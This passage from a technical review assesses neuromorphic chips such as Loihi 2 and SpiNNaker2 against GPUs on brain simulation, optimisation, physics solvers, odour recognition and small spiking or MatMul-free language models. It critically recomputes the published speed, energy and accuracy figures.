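The full model doesn't fit on BrainScaleS. A scaled-down version ran 10,000 times faster than biology and used about 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event, still 16,000 to 630,000 times the estimates for a real brain. The speed of these analog circuits doesn't depend on the network's size, but *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) warns that users have to map every new network to the hardware and configure it before each experiment.

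Graphcore designed its record-setting chips for machine learning. They have memory beside every core but no special circuits for spikes, so the record is evidence for local memory rather than for spiking hardware. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, and most of the rest was spent collecting spikes and delivering them to synapses. Using eight chips instead of four lowered the speed to 15.6 times real time.

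The record leaves out the roughly 134 seconds needed to prepare the network. Simulating 15 minutes of brain activity then takes only 40 seconds. Researchers can save and reuse the prepared network, but those trying many different wirings would spend most of their time waiting for preparation. The energy figures are also not fully comparable, because Graphcore's covers only the chips, while neuroAIx's covers whole circuit boards.

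### A worm and a fruit fly on Loihi 2

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. In October 2026, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi modeled all 302 neurons, with 3,119 synapses, on one Loihi 2 chip (*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*). They stimulated two touch-sensing neurons near the tail and simulated 300 milliseconds of activity in 15,000 steps. For comparison, they ran the same networks in NEURON, a standard program for detailed models of nerve cells, on an Nvidia Jetson board limited to 15 watts.

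| Network | Loihi 2 (seconds) | NEURON on Jetson (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two touch neurons, unconnected | 0.0243 | 12.47 | 514 |
| 18 active neurons | 0.0242 | 18.62 | 768 |
| All 302 neurons | 0.0258 | 31.19 | 1,211 |

For all 302 neurons, Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules and the Jetson used 28.5 joules, about 2,200 times as much. This comparison slightly favours the Jetson, because the researchers subtracted its idle power but not Loihi 2's.

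But the Jetson was very slow. It took 12.5 seconds, or 0.8 milliseconds per step, to simulate two unconnected neurons, which requires only a few additions and multiplications per step. Nearly all of that time must be software overhead. With all 302 neurons, a step took 2.1 milliseconds. In the microcircuit test, an RTX 4090 running a program written for spiking networks took 0.027 milliseconds per step for 77,000 neurons. The RTX 4090 is a much more powerful GPU, but the microcircuit is also 255 times larger than the worm's network. Even if all of the worm's synapses needed updating at every step, the whole run would require only 47 million updates, which one ordinary processor core could probably do in under a second. So most of the 1,211-fold advantage probably comes from using NEURON on a GPU for such a small network.

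In both simulations, only the two stimulated neurons fired, and the researchers had to tune Loihi 2's settings to match the spikes in NEURON. The simulations matched less closely below the firing threshold. Some activity appeared in 18 neurons on Loihi 2 and 13 in NEURON, and the correlation between the voltages was 0.43. The experiment shows that researchers can translate a standard biological model to Loihi 2, but it's a poor guide to the chip's speed.

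Sandia's fruit fly simulation is a harder test. Its researchers fit a map of the whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. Sandia reports that it ran over 100 times faster than simulations on conventional hardware, with the largest gains when few neurons were active. The fly has about 360 synapses per neuron, less than a tenth as many as the microcircuit, so its spikes are much easier to deliver. Sandia doesn't name the conventional machine or program in its summary, so the speedup is hard to judge.

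### Optimisation with competing neurons

A spiking network can search for a solution by letting neurons that represent incompatible choices inhibit one another. Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) use Sudoku as an example in *NeuroRing*. Five neurons represent each possible digit in each square, for a total of 3,645 neurons (9 × 9 × 9 × 5). When the neurons for a 7 in one square fire, they suppress those for a 7 elsewhere in the same row, column and box. Random input keeps the network from settling too early. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran the network on programmable chips with three easy puzzles, which an ordinary computer can solve without difficulty.

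A smaller problem shows why randomness helps. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the aim is to minimise

cost = −3x − 2y + 4xy

The best choice is x = 1 and y = 0, with a cost of −3. If the search starts at x = 0 and y = 1, the cost is −2, and changing either variable alone raises it, so a method that accepts only improvements gets stuck there. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse step, with probability exp(−increase/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. Changing x to 1 raises the cost by 1, so at T = 1 the method accepts that step about 37% of the time. Changing y to 0 then gives the best answer.

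*Solving QUBO on the Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Processor* (Pierro, Stratmann and colleagues, 2024) applies a parallel version of this method to problems of the same form with up to 1,000 variables. Loihi 2 found usable solutions in as little as a millisecond. The 37-fold saving in NeuroBench's optimisation test comes from this work. The desktop processor found better solutions when it had more time, so Loihi 2 is more attractive when a quick, fairly good answer is enough.

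In model predictive control, a robot plans its next few movements, makes the first one and then plans again, so a small error in one plan matters little. *Neuromorphic quadratic programming for efficient and scalable model predictive control* (2024) reports that Loihi 2 used over 200 times less energy for this planning than a laptop processor. The chip's limited precision kept it from reaching the exact optimum. On the largest problem, energy multiplied by time was 520 times lower, which implies that Loihi 2 was at most 2.6 times faster.

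### Physics simulations at Sandia

Engineers calculate how heat spreads or a beam bends by dividing the object into a mesh of small pieces. This finite element method produces a large set of equations, written Ax = b. The list x holds the unknown values, such as the temperature at each mesh point, b holds outside influences, and A describes how the points affect one another. Since each point interacts only with its neighbours, nearly all the entries in A are zero.

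Theilman and Aimone (2025), in *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, turn these equations directly into a spiking network, with no training:

1. Each mesh point gets 8 or 16 neurons. Spikes from half of them raise the estimate of x at that point, and spikes from the other half lower it. Between spikes, the estimate leaks towards zero.
2. A determines the weights between neurons at neighbouring points, and b determines a constant input to each neuron.
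3. Each neuron uses the spikes it receives to track the local error, b − Ax, and fires when its spike would reduce the error.
4. It also adds up the error over time, so that even a small error eventually makes it fire. Without this step, the network settles on slightly wrong values.

For the equation 2x = 6, the error starts at 6. The neurons that raise x fire until it reaches 3, then only often enough to replace what leaks away. The estimate keeps fluctuating, so the researchers average it. Averaging over ten times as many steps makes the error ten times smaller, whereas with independent random noise it would shrink only about threefold. The neurons correct one another's errors, so the timing of their spikes matters. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) adds that the network settles on the solution if the eigenvalues of the matrix A all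 have the same sign, which limits the kinds of problem it can solve.

On meshes of up to 967 points, a single Loihi 2 chip's answers differed from those of a conventional solver by about 4% on average and 8% at most. The same network was far more accurate on an ordinary processor using more precise numbers. Conjugate gradient, a standard method, was also 10 to 20 times faster on an Intel server processor than Loihi 2 was.

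Theilman and Aimone estimate that the processor used about 0.5 joules for the largest of these meshes. Loihi 2 used about 0.3 joules for a complete run, or 0.05 to 0.08 counting only the extra energy for finding a new solution. The processor therefore used about 1.7 to 10 times as much energy as Loihi 2. The true difference could be smaller, because they assumed that the processor drew 100 watts instead of measuring it, and the processor dates from 2012. The processor also solved the equations to a tolerance of 0.1%, a much stricter standard than Loihi 2 met.

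The scaling results are more encouraging. With N cores, the speedup over one core is

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the work that cannot run in parallel. If s is 0.2%, no number of cores can make the program more than 500 times faster. On a system with 32 Loihi 2 chips, doubling the cores nearly halved the time up to several hundred cores, which implies that s is under 1%. The single-core time is an extrapolation, since the problem doesn't fit on one core. When the researchers enlarged the mesh along with the number of cores, the time stayed almost constant up to a point. But on a mesh of about 20,000 points, they estimate that Loihi 2 used up to 15 joules and the old server processor 20, a modest difference.

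### Robots, sound and heartbeats

In *Neuromorphic force-control in an industrial task* (2024), a spiking network controlled the force a robot applied. Each decision took 1.5 milliseconds on Loihi 2 and 1.4 on a laptop processor, but Loihi 2 used 53 microjoules and the laptop processor 3,800, about 72 times as much. These figures exclude idle power, as in the pole-balancing experiment. The saving matters little for an industrial arm, whose motors use far more energy than its controller, but it could matter for a very small drone.

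Neuromorphic hardware can lose all of its energy advantage on short jobs. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a network on SpiNNaker2 that generates paths and takes 5 to 12 microseconds per step. The simulation uses less energy than on a processor or GPU, but communicating with the board uses 10 to 100 times more energy than communicating with a processor or GPU. The researchers expect this communication overhead to matter less if the network runs continuously.

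*Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that Loihi 2 is significantly faster and more energy-efficient than conventional hardware on audio tasks such as voice recognition. But NeuroBench's spoken-word test showed that spiking networks don't always do better with sound.

Another design imitates the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, by responding only to unexpected signals. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that in simulated tests the design detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy, within a fifth of a beat. If the 98% applies to single beats, the device would make about 2,000 mistakes over the about 100,000 heartbeats in a day, too many for a monitor that alerts a doctor to each irregular beat.

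### The odour-recognition dispute

The best-known demonstration on the first Loihi was a network that seemed to learn smells from a single exposure. Imam and Cleland (2019) modelled it on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, and described it in *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2020.

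The data came from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel. A stronger reading made the corresponding neuron fire earlier, so each of ten gases produced its own pattern of spike times. The network learned one sample of each gas through a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. For the main tests, the researchers replaced 60% of the readings in those same samples with random values. Inhibitory neurons then shifted the spikes over five cycles, which took about two milliseconds on Loihi, until the pattern resembled that of a gas the network had learned.

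The spiking network usually identified the gas. A conventional deep network needed 3,000 noisy samples of each gas to match it, though it did better than the spiking network with more training. After learning acetone, the conventional network could no longer identify toluene, while the spiking network could still identify both.

*Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, 2023) repeated the experiment and found three problems.

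The first problem was in the data. The sensors' readings drift over time, and the people who recorded them had tested one gas after another over nine months instead of mixing the order. The drift therefore indicated roughly when a recording was made, and so which gas was being tested. Dennler and colleagues gave the network readings from 15 seconds into each recording, five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, and it picked out the toluene recordings just as well.

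Second, the network failed when the researchers trained it on one recording of a gas and tested it on another. In the original test, about 29 of the 72 readings (40%) were identical to the training readings. When they also corrected for drift, the network failed on new recordings even without added noise.

Third, an eight-line program was at least as accurate as the network and ran faster on a laptop. It stored the ten samples and chose the one with the most readings identical to those in the test.

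Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024), in *Reply to*, accepted the description of the dataset but argued that drift was irrelevant, because they had studied how to restore a known pattern hidden by noise. They also accepted that the network didn't recognise separate releases of a gas. The sensors stood far apart, so each release reached them in different concentrations. The full biological system corrects for this at an earlier stage, which they had left out.

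Their best objection was to the eight-line program, which always names one of the ten gases, even for random readings, whereas the Loihi network rejected 99 of 100 random patterns. The program also fails if every reading rises by one unit, because no readings then match exactly. When they gave it a different measure of similarity and a minimum score, it identified only 8.2% of the noisy samples.

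The first part of this objection is easy to address. The original work divided readings into 16 levels. If the random values are spread evenly across these levels, random readings should match a stored gas in about 4 or 5 places, while a sample with 60% noise should match in about 31. Requiring at least 15 matches would reject nearly all the random patterns while still accepting the real samples. The program would still fail if every reading shifted, so it could not replace a working electronic nose. But a trivial program could pass the main test, and the network did not recognise smells in the ordinary sense.

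A convincing test would use separate recordings for training and testing, made on different days with the gases in random order. It would include unfamiliar gases, as well as recordings with no gas, where any success must come from a flaw in the data. Researchers should also try the simplest method they can think of before comparing chips. If a few lines of code solve the task, a neuromorphic chip's advantage over a large conventional network is weak evidence of the chip's merits.

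### Where the gains are largest

The most favourable results come from small networks that have few active connections and process a stream of data one input at a time. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) describes a recurrent network that used over 1,000 times less energy on Loihi than a conventional counterpart used on a GPU, and ran more than twice as fast. The network fit on a single Loihi core, so its spikes never had to cross the chip. The GPU processed one input at a time in this comparison. Processing 100 at once narrowed the gap, but Loihi still used less energy.

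Sparse connections also help, because Loihi 2 can work with zeros scattered irregularly among the weights, according to *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025). Sparsity doesn't always make a network faster, as Yik and colleagues found with image networks. The microcircuit is far larger, and each of its spikes has to reach thousands of synapses. GPUs and machine-learning chips have overtaken SpiNNaker at running it.

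## Language models on neuromorphic chips

Language models are much larger than the networks that have done best on neuromorphic chips, and most of their units are active at every step. However, they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which suits the hardware because a device with a single user handles one input at a time. Researchers have run small language models on SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2, but only after replacing the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones.

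### Why a standard transformer fits badly

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. For each token, every layer of a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. This step, called attention, lets the model look up any earlier word precisely, but the model has to store every key and value.

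Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this store, in bytes, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last 2 is for the two bytes each number takes. For Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the result is about 131 KB per token. One token would fill the synapse memory of a Loihi 2 core, and a paragraph of about 100 words would fill a chip. At 128,000 tokens the store takes 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights.

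Attention also requires a kind of multiplication that neuromorphic cores are not designed for. It multiplies queries by keys, both of which the model computes from the text, whereas a neuromorphic core multiplies its inputs by weights already stored in its memory. The core would therefore first have to write each new key into memory as if it were a weight.

### A first language model on SpiNNaker2

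A recurrent network avoids the growing store by summarising the earlier text in a state of fixed size. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip* (Nazeer, Schöne and Mukherji, 2023) describes a recurrent network whose units send a message only when their state passes a threshold. This network was the first language model on a neuromorphic chip, and it matched LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers.

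The same type of network also recognised hand gestures on SpiNNaker2. According to *SpiNNaker2*, the network used less energy on this chip than on two Nvidia GPUs when each device processed one input at a time. Unlike a GPU, SpiNNaker2 saved no additional energy with larger batches.

### The MatMul-free model

*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language model better suited to neuromorphic chips. The model avoids matrix multiplication ("MatMul") in two ways.

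First, every weight in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1. A unit with inputs of 3, 5, −2 and 4 and weights of 1, 0, −1 and 1 adds the first and last inputs, skips the second and subtracts the third, which gives 3 + 4 − (−2) = 9.

Second, a recurrent state h replaces attention:

h[t] = f[t] × h[t−1] + (1 − f[t]) × c[t]

Here c is new information from the current token, and f, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that remains. If h is 0.8, c is 0.2 and f is 0.9, the new state is 0.74. This is close to the equation for a leaky neuron, except that the model calculates a new leak for each token. Each unit still needs a few multiplications, but they involve only its own numbers. In the version with 370 million parameters (mostly weights), the whole state is 1,024 numbers in each of 24 layers, however long the text is.

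Zhu and colleagues first tried to keep attention and restrict its numbers to −1, 0 and 1, but the network failed to learn. A model that replaces attention with a state of fixed size cannot retain everything it reads. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *SpikingBrain2.0* that such models often do worse at finding exact details in long texts.

On six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense, the MatMul-free model was slightly less accurate than transformers of the same size that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same text. Guessing would score about 33%.

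| Parameters | MatMul-free model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 46.2% | 48.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The researchers extrapolate from these models' training errors and predict that the MatMul-free design will overtake the transformer at about 10²³ arithmetic operations of training. This is far beyond their data, since their largest model received only about a sixtieth of that training. The gap in accuracy between the two designs widens and then narrows again.

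They also built a circuit for the model on a programmable chip and claimed that it could run a billion-parameter model faster than people read, using 13 watts. In the 2024 version of the paper, this claim is a projection. They timed a single block (one of the model's repeated layers) and assumed a 64-fold speedup that they had not yet implemented. The projected speed of 23.8 tokens a second for the 1.3-billion-parameter model looks like a mistake. With the speedup, their table gives 7.13 milliseconds for a block of that width, so 24 blocks would take 171 milliseconds, or about 6 tokens a second. At the speed they measured, one token would take 11 seconds.

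### Running it on 24 Loihi 2 chips

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted the 370-million-parameter version to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The chip works with whole numbers, so they used 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals between layers, which did not reduce accuracy in tests on a GPU. They then put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip.

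When the model processes a prompt, all the tokens are available in advance, so a new token can enter the first of the 24 chips at every time step while earlier ones move through the rest. When it generates text, each token depends on the one before it, so only one chip works at a time.

The table compares the results with those for Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU and its small Jetson Orin Nano. Each machine handled one conversation at a time, and the GPU generation figures are for 500-token sequences.

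| Model and hardware | Generating: tokens per second | Generating: millijoules per token | Reading 8,000 tokens: tokens per second | Reading 8,000 tokens: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| MatMul-free, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 51,600 | 1.4 |
| Transformer of the same size, H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 | 55,400 | 4.3 |
| Qwen transformer, 500 million parameters, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 3,861 | 4.4 |

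Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as the H100 running the same model and used 25 times less energy, but the H100 processed a long prompt nearly eight times as fast as Loihi 2 and used less than half the energy.

The H100's result for generation is a poor measure of what the chip can do. Even at 16 bits per weight, the model takes up only 740 MB. An H100 can read at least 2 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it can fetch every weight in less than 0.4 milliseconds, yet each token took 75 milliseconds. Most of that time was probably software overhead, since the host computer has to start many small programs on the GPU one after another for every token. The Jetson, a far weaker device, generated text from a larger model at the same speed, 13.4 tokens a second.

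Processing several conversations at once would spread this overhead across them. If a batch of 25 took the same time and power as one conversation, the H100 would use about 404 millijoules per token, the same as Loihi 2. With a batch of 100, it would use about 101 millijoules. Larger batches would draw somewhat more power, so the break-even point is probably a little above 25.

Loihi 2 might also benefit from handling several conversations at once, though Abreu and colleagues did not test this. Its chips together drew about 17 watts when generating text and 25 when reading, so idle chips saved little power. With 24 conversations, each at a different block, all the chips could work at once if they had room to store a separate state for each conversation.

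A long prompt works like a batch even with one user, because the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for many tokens. The H100's energy per token fell from 6.1 millijoules for a prompt of 500 tokens to 1.4 for 8,000 and 0.9 for 16,000. Loihi 2 has no weights to fetch and stayed at 3.7 millijoules, so it used less energy than the H100 on prompts of up to 1,000 tokens and more on those of 4,000 or longer.

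The Jetson is the fairer comparison, because people would use it for the same jobs. Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy. It took 99 milliseconds to read a 500-token prompt and produce the first new token, while the Jetson took 659 milliseconds with a similar-sized transformer, a delay that users of a voice assistant would notice. But the Jetson's models used 16-bit numbers, and numbers with fewer bits would probably have saved energy. The Qwen model was also much better, averaging 51.1% on the six tests compared with 39.6% for the MatMul-free model. Abreu and colleagues think that Qwen's training method would raise the MatMul-free model to a similar level.

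Loihi 2's figures leave out the first and last layers, which convert tokens to numbers and back. The last layer would need about seven more chips. The researchers do not expect these chips to slow the model much, but the chips would increase power use.

From a test of one block on one chip, they had also estimated that generation would use 59 millijoules per token. The 24 chips used 405 millijoules, almost seven times as much. Xu and colleagues cite a tenfold energy saving over small GPUs for language models on Loihi 2, which is closer to the saving implied by the single-chip estimate than to the twofold saving on 24 chips.

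### A projected gain from sparsity

The MatMul-free model makes little use of Loihi 2's ability to skip silent units, because only about 10% of its multiply-accumulates involve a zero signal. Richter, Lin and colleagues trained the model to produce many more zeros in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (August 2026).

One method puts a threshold Δ in front of every matrix of weights. A signal between −Δ and Δ becomes zero, and any other signal moves towards zero by Δ. With Δ = 0.5, a signal of 0.3 becomes 0, 1.2 becomes 0.7 and −2 becomes −1.5. The largest signals, which language models depend on heavily, therefore survive. During training, the network learns a separate Δ for each matrix using a surrogate gradient, and a penalty discourages non-zero signals. Earlier methods zeroed over 90% of the inputs to one large matrix in each block but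 removed only about a quarter of the model's multiply-accumulates. This method removed 80% of them, not counting the last layer.

Richter and colleagues did not run this sparse model on Loihi 2. They took the speed that Abreu and colleagues had measured and multiplied it by

1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ) × 1/r

Here r is the fraction of multiply-accumulates that remain, and ρ is the activation density of the signals between chips. The 0.2 comes from an estimate that communication between chips takes up 20% of the time. For generating text, r is 0.20 and ρ is 0.67:

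1/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) × 1/0.20 = 1.07 × 5 ≈ 5.4

This would raise the speed from 41.5 tokens a second to 224 and cut the energy from 405 millijoules to 75. During reading, one slow block holds up all the others, so the researchers used the values for the busiest block, 0.31 and 0.61, and got a gain of 3.5.

These gains are projections, and they are probably too high. Nearly all of the 5.4 comes from the factor 1/r, which assumes that halving the multiply-accumulates halves the time. But neuron updates set a minimum time per step on Loihi 2, as Yik, one of the paper's authors, had already found. The formula also assumes the original model had no zeros. Accounting for the 10% it already had would lower the gain to about 4.8, or slightly above that if Loihi 2's 16-bit signals rounded to zero less often. The sevenfold error in the single-chip estimate is another reason to wait for a measurement.

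The larger gains in the abstract, 37 times the speed and one-sixteenth the energy of a transformer on a Jetson, depend on both this projection and a favourable prompt length. They match the figures for reading 500 tokens, when the Jetson is least efficient. For 8,000 tokens, the same table gives six times the speed and a quarter of the energy.

The zeros also reduce accuracy. The average score on four tests fell from 41.88% to 39.74%. Guessing would score about 31%, so the sparse model lost about a fifth of the lead over guessing. With a weaker penalty, it lost only 0.64 points and still skipped about 70% of the multiply-accumulates. But the 2.7-billion-parameter model lost 2.09 points with the same weak penalty, so larger models may lose more accuracy.

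### Spiking models that run on other hardware

Much larger language models are now designed to use spikes, but they run on GPUs. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built two, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, they further trained an existing Qwen model on about 150 billion tokens, which they estimate is about 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. They report similar performance to other open models.

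SpikingBrain's neurons have no leak and turn each signal into a whole number of spikes in a single step. A GPU processes that number directly. A future neuromorphic chip could spread it over time as separate spikes, and 69% of the resulting values would be zero. The 7-billion-parameter model is best known for starting its answer to a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times sooner. This speedup comes from replacing full attention with a fixed-size state and a window of recent tokens, not from spikes, and many non-spiking models do the same.

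Its successor, SpikingBrain2.0, has 5 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues converted it from another Qwen model in under 7,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s, and it kept over 95% of the original's performance on general tests. The GPU version uses 8-bit floating-point numbers instead of spikes. For the spiking version, the researchers simulated a chip and found that it would use 46.5% less power than a design for ordinary 8-bit numbers at the same clock speed.

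Some researchers convert existing models without retraining. In 2026 Xu and colleagues converted models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and reported that they used up to 13 times less energy than 4-bit versions. They offer the method as inspiration for future neuromorphic chips. In *SpikeMLLM*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) converted models that handle both images and text. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, lost only 1.19% of its performance on average.

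The "spikes" in *SpikeMLLM* are close to ordinary binary numbers. If every spike counts as one, a 4-bit signal can need 15 time steps. *SpikeMLLM* uses three time steps, where spikes count as 1, 2 and 4, so spikes at the first and third steps represent 5. The spikes also carry a plus or minus sign. *SpikeMLLM* reports that a circuit designed for this method had 25.8 times the power efficiency of a GPU. However, the GPU used 16-bit numbers, so some of the saving comes from lower precision, which doesn't require spikes.

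Spikes do not necessarily save energy by themselves. In *SymbolicLight V1*, Liu (2026) trained a 194-million-parameter spiking language model of the same name from scratch and compared it with a 201-million-parameter GPT-2, an older transformer design. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, the spiking model generated 22.8 tokens a second at 2,848 millijoules per token, while GPT-2 generated 91.5 tokens a second at 905 millijoules per token. The energy figures are rough because Liu read the GPU's power only once after each run.

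About 90% of the signals from SymbolicLight's first spiking layer were zero, but the GPU software multiplied by the zeros anyway. The software also updated the layer's neurons one time step after another, which is inefficient on a GPU. SymbolicLight drew less power than GPT-2 (65 watts against 83) but took four times as long, so it used about three times as much energy. The energy gap was much smaller on an ordinary processor, where SymbolicLight used 4,559 millijoules and GPT-2 used 3,752.

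A neuromorphic chip could skip the zeros, but only some of SymbolicLight's layers receive spikes. The rest, including its attention, use ordinary numbers. Liu sensibly does not estimate how much energy the model would use on such a chip.

### How far behind they are

The energy figures for the larger models are the ones furthest from a working neuromorphic chip:

| Model | Parameters | Source of its energy figures |
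|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free model | 370 million | Measured on 24 Loihi 2 chips |
| Sparse MatMul-free model | 370 million | Projected from the Loihi 2 measurements |
| SymbolicLight V1 | 194 million | Rough readings on a GPU and a processor |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Simulated chip |
| SpikeMLLM | Up to 72 billion | Circuit design |

Richter and colleagues call the MatMul-free model the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, but the version that ran on Loihi 2 had 370 million parameters. Patel and Singh put the largest models of 2026 at about a trillion parameters or more, which would make them roughly 2,700 times as large.

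The difference in training computation is even greater. By a common rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training the 370-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, or about 300,000 times as many.

By late 2026, the leading models were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics and completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The model on Loihi 2 scored 23% on the harder of its two sets of school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The converted models are far more capable than the Loihi 2 model, but most of their ability came from conventional models that were well behind the leaders.

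## Why GPUs still dominate general machine learning

GPUs bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, according to Patel and Singh, who judge that neuromorphic chips are not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. For example, the language model on Loihi 2 occupied 24 chips but would fill less than 1% of the memory of one H100.

### On-chip memory is fast but small

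A Loihi 2 core keeps its weights in SRAM, which is built from the same kind of transistors as the processor and normally needs six of them per bit. A GPU's external memory, DRAM, needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, so it is much denser and cheaper, though slower to access. IBM's NorthPole, a large chip, has 224 MB of on-chip memory, according to *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025). At six transistors per bit, that memory uses about half of the chip's 22 billion transistors. An H100 has a similar chip area but comes with 80 GB of external memory, about 360 times as much.

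Abreu and colleagues fitted about 15 million of the model's parameters on each chip. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 65,000 chips, or 56 Hala Point machines holding about 18 billion parameters each. At one byte per parameter, the same model would fit in the external memory of 13 H100s.

Intel gives a higher figure for Kapoho Point, a board with eight Loihi 2 chips. It says the board "can stack" and allows models with up to a billion parameters, which would be 125 million per chip if a single board is enough. If Intel means a stack, eight boards would hold about a billion parameters at the ratio that Abreu and colleagues achieved, so the figures don't conflict. But Intel probably just multiplied the chip's limits by eight. Eight times 120 million synapses is 960 million, and Intel's other limit for the board, eight million variables in an optimisation problem,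 is eight times the chip's million neurons. In that case each parameter gets only about one bit of memory, unless the network reuses weights in many places.

Even by Intel's figure, a trillion-parameter model would need 8,000 chips. The MatMul-free model's main weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so each needs only two bits. A chip that stored nothing else could hold about 67 million of them, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 15,000 chips.

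Training needs far more memory than inference. Standard methods store a precise copy of each weight, its latest gradient and some running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter in total. For a trillion parameters, this alone would fill nearly a million Loihi 2 chips. External memory has been in short supply since 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to Patel and Singh. The shortage may help designs that don't use external memory, but not enough to make up for needing so many chips.

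### Batching spreads the cost of a weight

On-chip memory saves energy because fetching a weight from off-chip memory takes far more energy than using it. Suppose a GPU uses 160 picojoules to fetch an 8-bit weight and 1 picojoule each time it applies the weight to an input. A single input then takes 161 picojoules. If the GPU fetches the weight once and applies it to a batch of 16 inputs, the energy per input falls to 160/16 + 1 = 11 picojoules, and with a batch of 160 it falls to 2. A chip that already holds the weight uses about 1 picojoule per input at any batch size, so its advantage falls from 161-fold to twofold as the batch grows from 1 to 160.

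Batching also makes a GPU faster. Suppose a GPU can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. Each one-byte weight allows one multiplication and one addition per input, so with a single input the GPU does only 6 trillion operations a second and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. It needs a batch of about 167 inputs to keep them busy.

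The gain is smaller in practice. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on an Nvidia L4, a low-power data-centre GPU. Going from one user to 64 raised its output from 1.5 to 19.2 tokens per joule, about 13-fold. Users share the weights, but the GPU has to read each conversation's stored keys and values separately. Each user also waited longer, 46 milliseconds per token instead of 9.

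A company serving millions of people can usually fill its batches, and batches are even easier to fill during training. When DeBole and colleagues fine-tuned a model for NorthPole, they used eight H100s to process 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at each step. Each GPU could therefore use a weight for up to 16,000 tokens. A drone or a hearing aid has only one stream of input, so neuromorphic hardware keeps much more of its advantage there than in a data centre.

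### Did GPUs choose the winning methods?

The methods that have scaled best use dense matrix multiplication and backpropagation, both of which suit GPUs. This fit may help explain why they scaled so well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices to train deep networks. Researchers had to wait for GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

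The same thing may be happening to newer ideas. Capsule networks, designed to recognise rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Hooker expects specialised chips to make such ideas even harder to pursue, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could lock the industry into using them. Hooker lists neuromorphic computing among the risky directions that need sustained funding, and notes that brains learn through local changes and from far fewer labelled examples than deep networks.

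A GPU can simulate a spiking network, though slowly, so researchers can test whether spiking networks learn more than conventional ones from the same data, or improve faster as they grow, without waiting for better chips. No published study appears to have found either advantage. On ImageNet, spiking networks still trail conventional ones. The MatMul-free language model, which doesn't use spikes but suits the same hardware, was no closer to the transformer's performance at 2.7 billion parameters than at 370 million.

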